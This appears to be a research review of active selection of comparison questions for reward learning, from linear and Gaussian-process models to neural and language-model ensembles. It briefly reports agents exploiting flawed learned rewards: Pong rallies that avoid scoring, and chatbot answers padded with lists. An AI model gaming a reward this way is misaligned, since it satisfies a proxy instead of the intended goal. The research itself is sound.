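Suppose there are two features, each pair differs by one unit in only one of them, and 5% of random pairs differ in the second. The values of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ are then 1.05 for the common feature and 20 for the rare one. Splitting the questions evenly makes both values 2, which is optimal. The variance for the rare feature falls tenfold, but the common feature loses nearly half its questions. Random selection needs about 2.3 times as many labels to reach the same determinant as the even split.

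Suppose the feature differences all have length 1 and point equally often in every direction. Then M is the identity matrix divided by d, and ψᵀM⁻¹ψ equals d for every possible question. Random draws therefore meet the Kiefer–Wolfowitz condition, so no design can improve on them by this criterion, however many weights there are.

When labels barely outnumber the reward model's weights, chosen questions can beat random ones by covering feature directions that a random sample leaves thinly covered by chance. Selection can also help when the feature differences between the compared options vary in length, because it can favour the longer ones.

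The equal-noise assumption holds only approximately for comparisons. If no reward difference exceeds 1, p(1 − p) stays between 0.20 and 0.25, and the linear theorem is a good approximation. With larger differences, some answers are nearly certain and so carry little information. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) notes that the value d is specific to the linear model and that its logistic counterpart may be much larger. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) still relies on the theorem for preference data, and other work applies optimal design to text embeddings.

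### What noise does to the best possible learner

The threshold calculation assumed a particular curve. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* covers what any learner can guarantee for a family of curves, using either chosen or random questions. The guarantee depends on how quickly the answer probability moves away from 50% on either side of the threshold.

If the answer probability jumps at the threshold t, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions n when the learner chooses them, but only as 1/n when they are random. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however close the question x is to t. The learner can keep a posterior over t and ask about its median, so that t is equally likely to lie on either side. For a version of this method, the expected error is at most √2·exp(−nc²/2), where c is the distance of the answer probability from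 50%. With 10% wrong answers, c is 0.4, and 62 questions are enough to bring the expected error below 1%. With 40% wrong answers, about 990 are enough.

Because the logistic curve crosses 50% gradually, the exponential advantage disappears. After n questions, the learner's excess error (how much more often it mispredicts than the best possible predictor) falls as 1/n if the questions are chosen and as n^(−2/3) if they are random. If the curve is very flat near 50%, the two rates become practically the same.

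A gap between 1/n and n^(−2/3) is still larger than the fixed ratios of 10 and 1.3 above. It arises because these learners do not assume a shape for the curve, so only answers near the threshold help locate the threshold. A learner that assumes a logistic curve, as reward models do, can also use distant answers. Its excess error falls as 1/n whether the questions are chosen or random, and choosing them improves only the constant.

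Adding features increases the error with both chosen and random questions, and it shrinks the relative advantage of choosing. With constants left out, Castro and Nowak's formulas give an excess error of 0.01% for chosen questions and 0.2% for random ones when learning a single threshold from 10,000 labels. For a moderately smooth boundary in 11 dimensions, the same formulas give about 7% and 10%.

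According to *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022), it was well known that active learning has no such advantage in the worst case. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that, for every class of predictors, active learning multiplies the leading term in the number of labels by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best predictor in the class. The two results are compatible because a fixed error rate yields only a fixed factor. Up to constants, the leading term could be around 50 times larger with passive learning if the best predictor errs 2% of the time, but only around 3 times larger if it errs 30% of the time.

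### Final error and the label ratio

Mussmann and Liang found the same pattern on 21 public datasets. They used logistic regression to test uncertainty sampling, which asks about the example whose predicted label is closest to fifty-fifty. Each run started with 100 random labels and went up to 1,000. The label ratio correlated at 0.79 with the inverse of the error that remained after training on all the data. Wherever that error was below 10%, the ratio was at least 3. In an artificial dataset with two heavily overlapping groups, the ratio was about 1 at a target error of 23%.

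Their explanation generalizes the threshold calculation to many features. Questions at the boundary have p(1 − p) = 1/4, and random questions have whatever the average happens to be, so

label ratio ≈ 1 / (4 × average p(1 − p)).

If the model's probabilities are right on average, this ratio lies between 1/(4·Err) and 1/(2·Err), where Err is the error the model would reach with unlimited data. An error of 5% gives a ratio of 5 to 10, while 30% gives at most 1.7. In the detour example with k = 4, even a learner that knew t would mispredict 28% of answers, which allows a ratio of up to 1.8, and the actual ratio was 1.3.

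Mussmann and Liang derive their upper bound by assuming that examples near the boundary have the same mix of other features as examples far from it. This assumption excludes any gain from rebalancing rare features, so the bound limits only the gain from skipping questions with predictable answers.

### How often people agree about text

Agreement between annotators gives a rough value for the average p(1 − p). If a random annotator prefers A with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). Substituting this into the formula gives

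label ratio ≈ 1 / (2 × (1 − agreement)).

An agreement rate of 95% would allow a ratio of 10, but published rates for text are much lower. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) report agreement among labellers who worked closely with the researchers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports agreement between crowdworkers and researchers at Anthropic. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on 300 samples from an automatically generated preference dataset, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) on which of two arguments is more persuasive. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart.

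| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Label ratio from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Annotators with each other | 56% | 1.1 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 1.4 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people, three days apart | 68% | 1.6 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 72% | 1.8 |
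| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labellers who produced the training data | 73% | 1.8 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | A separate group of labellers | 77% | 2.2 |
| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | nearly 80% | 2.5 |

These ratios are rough estimates, but they are far below the ratio of nearly 30 for error-free answers. Even a learner with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty would save at most about half its labels by skipping predictable comparisons.

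The error rates of finished reward models support the same conclusion. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model picked the human winner in 74% of general comparisons and 88% of mathematical ones, excluding ties. Treating the corresponding error rates as final gives a ratio of at most 1.9 for general prompts and between 2 and 4 for mathematics. If the model could still improve with more data, its final error would be lower and the ratio higher.

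Some datasets report much better agreement, partly because their makers removed disagreements. They use weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large disagreements most. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality controls, which included keeping only the three most similar of up to five annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 after similar filtering, and also drops pairs on which the remaining annotators strongly disagree. With all annotations included, Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 data and 0.268 for MultiPref, another preference dataset.

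Filtering gives cleaner training data, but the discarded answers still cost money. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%, and it tripled the labelling cost.

### Where the analogy to language reward models is loose

Different kinds of noise can produce the same agreement rate. If every pair had the same 16% chance of a wrong answer, two annotators would agree 73% of the time, yet Castro and Nowak's exponential gain would survive because the noise is constant. If the errors come from close calls, the gain shrinks as in the logistic calculation. Real annotators seem to make both kinds of error. In the repeat test of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. Close calls were less reliable, but people also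 reversed about a quarter of their clear preferences. The test had only 75 comparisons, so these percentages are uncertain.

Text comparisons that are hard to judge may also be less useful than the formula implies, because some pairs of answers are very similar. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones but were still worth including.

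A reward model that is told which person gave each answer can predict some of the disagreement between people instead of treating it all as noise. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Predicting some of these would lower the model's final error and leave more for active selection to gain. In the repeat test, people contradicted themselves 32% of the time, which suggests a limit to how much of the disagreement can be predicted.

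The boundary is also hard to find. The formula assumes calibrated probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues found that reward models can be far too confident. One large model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. A learner looking for predictions near 50% would miss many of those ties.

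The mathematics also describes logistic regression on fixed features as it approaches its final error. Training a language reward model usually changes the whole network, including the features, and the labels may run out long before the error levels off. Mussmann and Liang thought their result might extend to neural networks, whose last layer is equivalent to logistic regression, and cited earlier experiments on three image datasets. The label ratio in those experiments was 6 at 1% error, 2 at 10% and 1 at 35%. The ratio falls as error rises, as their formula predicts, but the first two values are below the predicted ranges of 25 to 50 at 1% error and 2.5 to 5 at 10%.

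## Neural reward models for games and simulated robots, 2017 to 2021

The linear reward models for robots needed someone to choose a few features by hand. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed that step by using a neural network that learned from comparisons which aspects of its input mattered. The input was a simulated robot's state and movements or, for Atari games, the last four screen images. The program still chose its comparisons, but it used a much cruder estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, and its choices no longer reliably outperformed random selection.

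### Why the exact posterior is lost

The reward network for the simulated robots was small, with two layers of 64 units, but the connections between those layers alone had 4,096 weights, compared with four or five in the linear reward model for the car.

A neural network's posterior is hard to sample more because of its shape than its size. A random walk could sample the linear posterior because it has a single peak, but a neural network's posterior has a vast number of them. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's rewards unchanged, so every good setting of the weights has a copy for each ordering of the units. Missing these copies would do no harm, but networks trained from different starting points can also arrive at different reward functions that fit the answers about equally well. A walk that stays near one of these functions provides no information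 about the others.

### Disagreement among three networks

Christiano and colleagues replaced the posterior with an ensemble of three networks. Their program chose comparisons as follows:

1. It trained each network on its own random sample of the recorded comparisons, drawn with replacement. Each sample misses about 37% of the comparisons, which helps to make the networks differ.
2. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would label, all from the agent's own behaviour.
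3. Each network predicted which clip a person would prefer.
4. The program kept the pairs on which the three predictions had the highest variance and sent them to people.

If three networks give clip A a 90%, 80% and 10% chance of being preferred, the variance of their predictions is 0.13. If all three give it 50%, the variance is zero, even though the answer is completely uncertain. Like information gain, the rule therefore avoids questions for which every network predicts about 50%. When the average prediction is near 50%, the two rules rank questions almost identically.

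The weak point is that the method uses only three networks where the linear method used 1,000 samples. If the program counts only which clip each network favours, the variance is zero when all three agree and 0.22 when they split two to one, so a great many pairs tie for the highest variance.

The program also had to choose its questions from the agent's own behavior rather than construct them, because Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could put the simulator into any state they liked. Since the program kept one candidate pair in ten, it could raise the share of any type of question at most tenfold.

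### The ablation of 2017

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and seven Atari games. Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. One ablation replaced the chosen comparisons with random ones. It used 700 labels per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game, with results averaged over five runs for each robot task and three for each game. A program supplied the labels by checking which clip had earned more reward.

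They report the results as learning curves, without a number for each task, and write that choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving later wrote that in the same experiments it improved performance in around three quarters of the tasks, with large variation between them. That is about 11 of the 15 tasks. If selection made no difference and each task were a coin flip, 11 or more would favour it about 6% of the time. With so few runs per curve, this is modest evidence that selection helped on average, and it is little help in estimating how many labels selection saved.

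In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. New comparisons had to come from what the agent was currently doing. The random baseline drew its pairs from the same stream of fresh clips, so the learner could gain a lot from up-to-date comparisons without any acquisition function.

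Using fewer labels would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one training run cost about $25.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games, six of them from the 2017 study, with up to 6,800 labels per game. The group, which included several of the 2017 researchers, abandoned active selection and drew clips uniformly at random, because selecting by ensemble disagreement had not improved on random selection and had slowed the reward model's updates. They give no figures for this comparison. They wrote that they would ideally have chosen clips by the reward model's uncertainty.

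### Harder tasks gain more

Selection did better in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which averaged each curve over ten runs, more than the previous study. Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced a training method that reuses the agent's old experience, recalculating the rewards for that experience whenever the reward model changes. They compared random selection with ensemble disagreement, again among three networks, and with entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to fifty-fifty. They again used error-free simulated labels.

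The results depended on the task:

| Task | Did choosing by uncertainty beat random selection? |
|---|---|
| Quadruped (a four-legged robot walking) | Yes |
| Walker (a two-legged robot walking) | No extra gain |
| Cheetah (a two-legged robot running) | No extra gain |
| Drawer Close, Window Open (robot arm) | Little difference |
| Door Open, Button Press, Sweep Into, Drawer Open (robot arm) | Generally yes |

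Lee and colleagues describe the tasks that showed no gain as relatively simple. On an easy task, random comparisons may soon produce a good enough reward model, so choosing better comparisons would not help. Two of the tasks that gained, Sweep Into and Drawer Open, had budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 labels, while the other arm tasks had at most 10,000.

Entropy sampling also beat random selection on Quadruped, even though it does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. This is probably because the labels had no errors, so the method could not favor comparisons with noisy labels. The result may therefore not hold for human labels.

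PEBBLE also improved the pool of candidate clips. An untrained agent moves nearly at random, so its clips look alike and are hard to judge. Lee and colleagues first had the agent explore without a task, rewarding it for reaching states far from those it had already visited. This sped up learning and improved the final behaviour on Quadruped. Like the improvement from fresh clips in 2017, this one came from changing which questions were available and did not depend on how the program chose among them.

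### Six ways of choosing

A second study from the same laboratory, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), tested more selection rules on a new benchmark whose simulated labellers each have one flaw. One labeller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another answers according to the logistic model, and others skip questions, declare ties or give more weight to the end of a clip.

They compared six selection rules on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons and ten runs each. The rules were random selection, disagreement, entropy, coverage, coverage combined with disagreement, and coverage combined with entropy. Coverage ignores the reward model and picks pairs that are as different as possible. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

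The labeller that declares ties calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than 10% of the current agent's average reward for a clip of that length. The uncertainty rules selected more pairs that it labelled as ties than the other rules did, but still led to better agents. A tie can be informative if some of the networks had predicted a clear winner, because the label corrects them. Near-ties were a problem in the 2019 robot studies because people had to guess, whereas this labeller reliably labels them as ties.

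Wrong answers did more damage. PEBBLE often performed poorly with the labeller that made mistakes and the one that followed the logistic model.

Lee and colleagues tested the selection rules on only one task, the only walking or running task on which *PEBBLE* had already found a clear gain. Disagreement nevertheless became a common choice. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in every experiment, on the grounds that it had reliably produced better agents than the other rules Lee and colleagues discussed.

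### The same rule with a worse estimate of uncertainty

The most detailed figures come from tasks in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without running the simulator. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) compared selection methods on five such tasks, and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) extended the comparison to 16.

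They estimated uncertainty in two ways. One was an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights. The other was dropout, which uses a single network and runs it many times, each time switching off a random part of its last layer, so that the spread of the outputs can serve as a measure of uncertainty. Both estimates fed into the same disagreement rule. In the table, 100 is the score of an agent trained on the true reward and 0 that of an agent acting at random:

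| Task | Random comparisons | Disagreement, ensemble | Disagreement, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

Choosing comparisons by disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks when an ensemble estimated uncertainty, but lost to it on four of the five when dropout was used instead. The acquisition function and the pool were the same, so the difference comes from the uncertainty estimate. A poor estimate can make the chosen comparisons worse than random ones because the labels go to less informative comparisons.

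Shin and colleagues write that ensemble disagreement beat random selection on all five tasks, but in their results it was 21 points behind random selection on the merging traffic task. Each result is an average of only three runs, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

Ensemble disagreement was ahead on 14 of the 16 tasks, but by less than five points on six of those. Shin and colleagues show that most of the 11 added tasks are poor tests of how to choose comparisons, because the reward learned from those comparisons hardly affects how well agents do. When they replaced the true reward with a constant, agents on many of these tasks did about as well as before, because imitating the recorded behaviour was enough. On one HalfCheetah task, agents scored 4,096 with the true reward and 3,984 with a constant one.

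### Gaussian processes keep the posterior

It is possible to drop the assumption of a linear reward without using a neural network. Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2020 that neural networks have so many parameters that active learning becomes infeasible or loses its advantage. They used a Gaussian process instead, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. It has no fixed list of weights. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, and it measures the similarity of trajectories i and j by

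k(i, j) = exp(−θ · ‖φ(i) − φ(j)‖²),

where φ stands for the features, as before, and θ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. (The version they used has an extra term that fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at zero.) An answer about one trajectory changes the estimated rewards of its neighbours a lot and those of distant trajectories hardly at all. For any new trajectory, the model gives both an expected reward and a variance, which is large in regions that no question has covered.

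The exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process once people answer with comparisons, so Bıyık and colleagues fit a Gaussian at its peak, using the curvature there. This works because the posterior over the rewards has a single peak, as in the linear case. A short formula then gives the information gain of any question.

In simulations of the driving and throwing tasks, reward models learned clearly faster from chosen questions than from random ones, but the size of the advantage depended on the test. Bıyık and colleagues tested the models on a deliberately varied set of trajectories because most random ones are uninteresting (for example, a car rolls slightly back and forth). They note that with a test set full of ordinary random trajectories, random questions could look as good as chosen ones or better.

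Ten people then taught a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each assigned different scores to eight targets, and the robot had to learn from comparisons which shots they preferred, with the speed and angle of the shot as its only two features. Everyone answered 15 chosen and 15 random questions for the Gaussian process, as well as 15 chosen questions for a linear reward:

| Reward model and questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
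|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen | 62% | 3.4 |

With the Gaussian process, both advantages of chosen questions over random ones were statistically significant. Unlike the user studies of 2017 to 2019, this one also had people answer random questions, so it measures how much choosing the questions helped when humans answered them. The prediction test was small, with five random questions per person, so the gap of 12 percentage points is about six answers out of 50. The linear reward failed because its best shot is always at an extreme of speed or angle, which rules out targets in the middle however good the questions were.

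The method does not extend easily to larger problems. After N questions, it stores a 2N × 2N table of similarities between all the trajectories used in those questions. Fifteen questions need a 30 × 30 table, while the 5,500 comparisons in the Atari experiments would need an 11,000 × 11,000 table. With standard methods, computing time grows with the cube of the table's width. Bıyık and colleagues also assume a small number of features. With many features, most trajectories are far apart, so an answer about one gives little information about the rest. They considered it unrealistic to use raw trajectories as features, so someone still had to design a few features.

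Other researchers tried to learn the features. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) adds features computed by a neural network to the hand-designed ones and trains that network on comparisons. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had people teach a robot each missing feature separately, by guiding it from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. Once the features are fixed, the reward can again be a weighted sum of a few numbers, and the learner can sample from a posterior over the weights.

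### What was lost before text

Active query selection had already become unreliable in games and simulated robots, so the difficulties of text cannot fully explain the small gains in language models. Noisy answers cannot explain the failures in this period either. Except for the deliberately flawed labellers in *B-Pref*, the labels in these comparisons of neural reward models came from programs that made no mistakes, and skipping predictable questions should save the most labels when answers are error-free.

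Poor uncertainty estimates are a more likely explanation than the complexity of the true reward. Christiano and colleagues point out that the rewards in their robot tasks were at most quadratic in the features, so a much simpler model could have learned them. The contrast between ensembles and dropout directly supports the uncertainty explanation.

Some of the decline may also come from a change in what researchers measured. The linear studies mostly compared the learned weights with the true ones, while the neural studies measured how well an agent performed after reinforcement learning. That performance varies a lot from run to run, and an agent may need only a roughly correct reward to do well, so such a test could miss a real saving in labels, particularly on easy tasks like Walker. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a more direct measure, and Gleave and Irving used it when they tried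 the same disagreement rule on an ensemble fine-tuned from a single language model.

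## The first test on a language model, 2022

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier project that had fine-tuned a language model on human feedback while choosing which outputs people should judge. In 2022 they tested three rules for selecting pairs of summaries, and none did significantly better than random selection. They attributed this to poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because all came from one pretrained model.

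One hope was that active selection would improve the labels as well as reduce their number. In an earlier project, a model trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries simply copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers thought that hurried labellers had preferred copied sentences because copying was a quick sign of accuracy. With fewer comparisons to make, labellers could spend longer on each one.

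### The experiment

The comparisons came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Gleave and Irving used 92,858 of them for training and 50,719 for testing. They also tested the reward models on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, which were absent from the training data. All the labels already existed, but the program received each one only after selecting that comparison.

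Their main reward model started from a language model with 417 million parameters, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher. To build an ensemble, they copied the pretrained network several times, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and trained all the layers. For each copy, they dropped a random half of the comparisons and gave the other half double weight. The members therefore differed in their training data and in the initial weights of their final layer, but all their other layers started with identical weights.

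For each of the 4,096 labels, the program drew 16 comparisons at random from the training set and kept one. Gleave and Irving compared four rules:

- Random selection keeps any of the 16.
- Least-confident selection is uncertainty sampling, which keeps the comparison predicted closest to fifty-fifty.
- Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random and keeps the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.
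- Maximum variance is the ensemble-disagreement rule that Christiano and colleagues had used.

Thompson sampling is an odd choice for this test. It favours summaries that might be excellent, which helps when the goal is to find the best option. But Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on all the test comparisons, including those between two poor summaries.

With five random seeds per rule, none of the active rules significantly beat random selection on the Reddit test set, with either 1,024 or 4,096 labels, or on the news summaries.

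### How large a gain the test could detect

Even with all 92,858 training labels, the 417M-parameter model matched people's choices on only 62% of the Reddit test comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. If its final error is 38%, the formula from Mussmann and Liang predicts that random selection needs at most 1.3 times as many labels as least-confident selection, or about 5,300 random labels to match 4,096 chosen ones.

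The experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size. The full dataset is four and a half doublings up from 4,096 labels. Even if accuracy had been at chance with 4,096 labels, it would have risen by an average of only 2.6 percentage points per doubling, so 30% more labels would add about one point. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy with the full dataset, also based on five seeds, was plus or minus three points.

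A larger saving in labels could also have gone unnoticed. If the model had already reached 58% with 4,096 random labels, four times as many would have added less than two points, on the same assumption of steady growth. The accuracy results are therefore weak evidence about the label ratio, and the stronger evidence against the ensemble comes from a separate test of its uncertainty estimates.

### Good probabilities, uninformative disagreement

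Gleave and Irving first checked whether the reward model was calibrated. For example, when a calibrated model gives its preferred summary a 70% chance of being the better one, it is right about 70% of the time. They sorted the model's predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The two matched reasonably well, and they matched more closely with larger models and more data.

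Next they tested whether disagreement within the ensemble showed where its predictions were wrong. One person's choice does not reveal how likely people in general were to make it, so Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and used it as an "oracle" in place of people. They drew artificial labels from the oracle's probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons with those labels, so they knew the true probability for every pair. They measured an ensemble's error by the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more.

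A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error. The highest correlation Gleave and Irving found was 0.36, with 42 ensemble members. With three members it was 0.25. The 0.36 was for the news summaries, not the Reddit posts that the active learner had to choose from. They squared it to estimate that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

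The oracle is a reward model, so this test leaves out any part of human judgement that reward models fail to capture. The correlation might well have been lower with real people as the oracle.

### How both results can hold

Calibration and a weak correlation may look contradictory, but an invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose an ensemble of three has not learned to notice invented facts in summaries:

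| Comparisons | True chance that people prefer A | Members' predictions for A | Variance | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs where only B contains an invented fact | 90% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0 | 20 points |
| 100 pairs where only A contains an invented fact | 50% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0 | 20 points |
| 100 pairs without invented facts | 70% | 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.007 | 0 |

The average prediction is 70% for every pair, and people prefer A in 210 of the 300 cases (70%), so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. But its members' predictions differ only in the last group, where their average is already right. Selecting pairs by maximum variance would therefore put every label in that group, although labels from the other two could train the members to predict that people dislike invented facts.

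Calibration can be a very low bar. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the example of a language model that ignores its context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency. That model is fully calibrated, even though it misses everything the context could tell it. They also split the error that better knowledge could remove into two parts:

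average error of the members = disagreement + error of the pooled prediction.

Disagreement here is the improvement in average log loss from pooling the predictions. If the members all make the same mistake, pooling does not help, so the whole error falls into the last term, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call invisible.

### Uneven noise and the least confident prediction

Least-confident selection does not use disagreement, so it needs a different explanation. Gleave and Irving argue that the noise in people's answers varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar spread. The least proficient labellers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the most difficult comparisons, while the most proficient agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest.

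If every comparison had equally noisy answers, the noise would not affect the ranking, as Houlsby and colleagues point out. With uneven noise, ignoring it can reverse the order. Imagine two candidates among the 16:

| Comparison | Predicted chance that people prefer A | Total uncertainty (bits) | Remaining if the reward were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical summaries | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 0 |
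| Two different summaries, where 85% of people would agree on the better one but the learner is unsure which it is | 60% | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

Least-confident selection picks pairs of nearly identical responses, whose labels are essentially random. Each draw has 16 candidates, so it will often include such a pair.

Maximum variance should avoid such near-ties, but it also failed to beat random selection, so uneven noise cannot be the whole explanation.

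### Members that start from the same weights

Gleave and Irving suspected that fine-tuning had left the ensemble members too similar. Each member had a new final layer, but that layer used features from the same pretrained language model. A few thousand comparisons may not change those features much. If the features don't distinguish a fluent summary containing an invented fact from an accurate one, every member is likely to make the same mistake.

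Work on image models had already provided some evidence for this. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights made similar mistakes and stayed close together in parameter space, while networks trained from random weights made different mistakes. The evidence from language tasks is more mixed. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning one pretrained model can produce a small set of distinct solutions that generalize differently. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model can therefore have some diversity, though probably much less than an ensemble trained from scratch.

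Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the idea directly on reward models. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 models in each set had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one model was used to pick the best of several outputs, models from a different pretraining run scored that output clearly lower than models from the same run did, at all three sizes.

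This supports the claim that shared pretraining hides errors, but separate pretraining does not expose all of them. When Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble of separately pretrained models as the reward in reinforcement learning, about half of the resulting chatbot answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. The members had learned the same bias toward lists. In another case, every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the user. The study did not test whether more varied ensembles choose better comparisons.

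Changing the base model changes a reward model's errors more visibly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The members of an ensemble built only on Llama would probably all prefer "Freedom", so disagreement among them would not show that the preference came from pretraining rather than the human labels.

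Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement a shared history removes. They trained small language models together up to a branching point, then continued each on the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully independent models, the share of disagreement lost was roughly

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

Branching halfway through training removed about 63% of the disagreement, and the formula predicts that about 82% would be lost if only the last tenth of training were separate. Reward models usually share all of their pretraining, which is far longer than fine-tuning. The formula may not apply exactly to reward models, because the models in this test were next-token predictors, while a reward model also gets a new final layer and a new task.

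### A trade-off between pretraining and uncertainty

Gleave and Irving saw a conflict between two ways of reducing the number of labels needed, fine-tuning a pretrained model and using disagreement within an ensemble to choose which examples to label. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the reward model stays close to a pretrained model that already represents text well. But if every ensemble member stays close to the same pretrained model, their disagreement is a poor measure of what they have yet to learn. Starting the members from different random weights would make them differ more, but would lose most of the benefit of pretraining.

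They suggested pretraining several smaller language models or building uncertainty into pretraining itself. They also thought an ensemble of thousands might be good enough, because the correlation had risen with the number of members. More members give a more precise estimate of disagreement but cannot reveal errors they all share.

Memory was another obstacle. In the interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving considered fine-tuning a fifth of a model with 70 billion parameters. Each ensemble member would then have 14 billion parameters of its own, which take up 28 gigabytes, so ten members would need 280 gigabytes. He called the study "a partial negative result" and thought that starting all the members from the same model was part of the problem, but he was not confident that it was the only cause.

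Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found nearly the opposite of what the trade-off suggests. With uncertainty-based selection, their pretrained classifiers needed up to five times fewer labels, while models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. The pretrained models could pick out unusual examples, such as rare product categories or objects against atypical backgrounds, that showed which of several possible tasks the user intended.

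Differences between the tasks could explain why the two studies got different results. Tamkin and colleagues used tasks in which a few rare examples settled an ambiguity, while the summary comparisons had noisy answers and perhaps no such decisive examples. The Tamkin result shows that active selection can still help a pretrained model, but it does not show that selection works with ensembles fine-tuned from one model.

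### What the study left open

The acquisition function might also explain the poor results. Gleave and Irving thought it unlikely to be the full explanation, because Christiano and colleagues had already succeeded with the maximum-variance rule. But that success was modest, and Ibarz and colleagues had since dropped the rule.

The fixed pool may also have made the benefit of choosing pairs look smaller than it is, as Gleave and Irving warned. The program could select only from pairs of summaries that earlier researchers had collected for other reasons, and those researchers say they had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to include.

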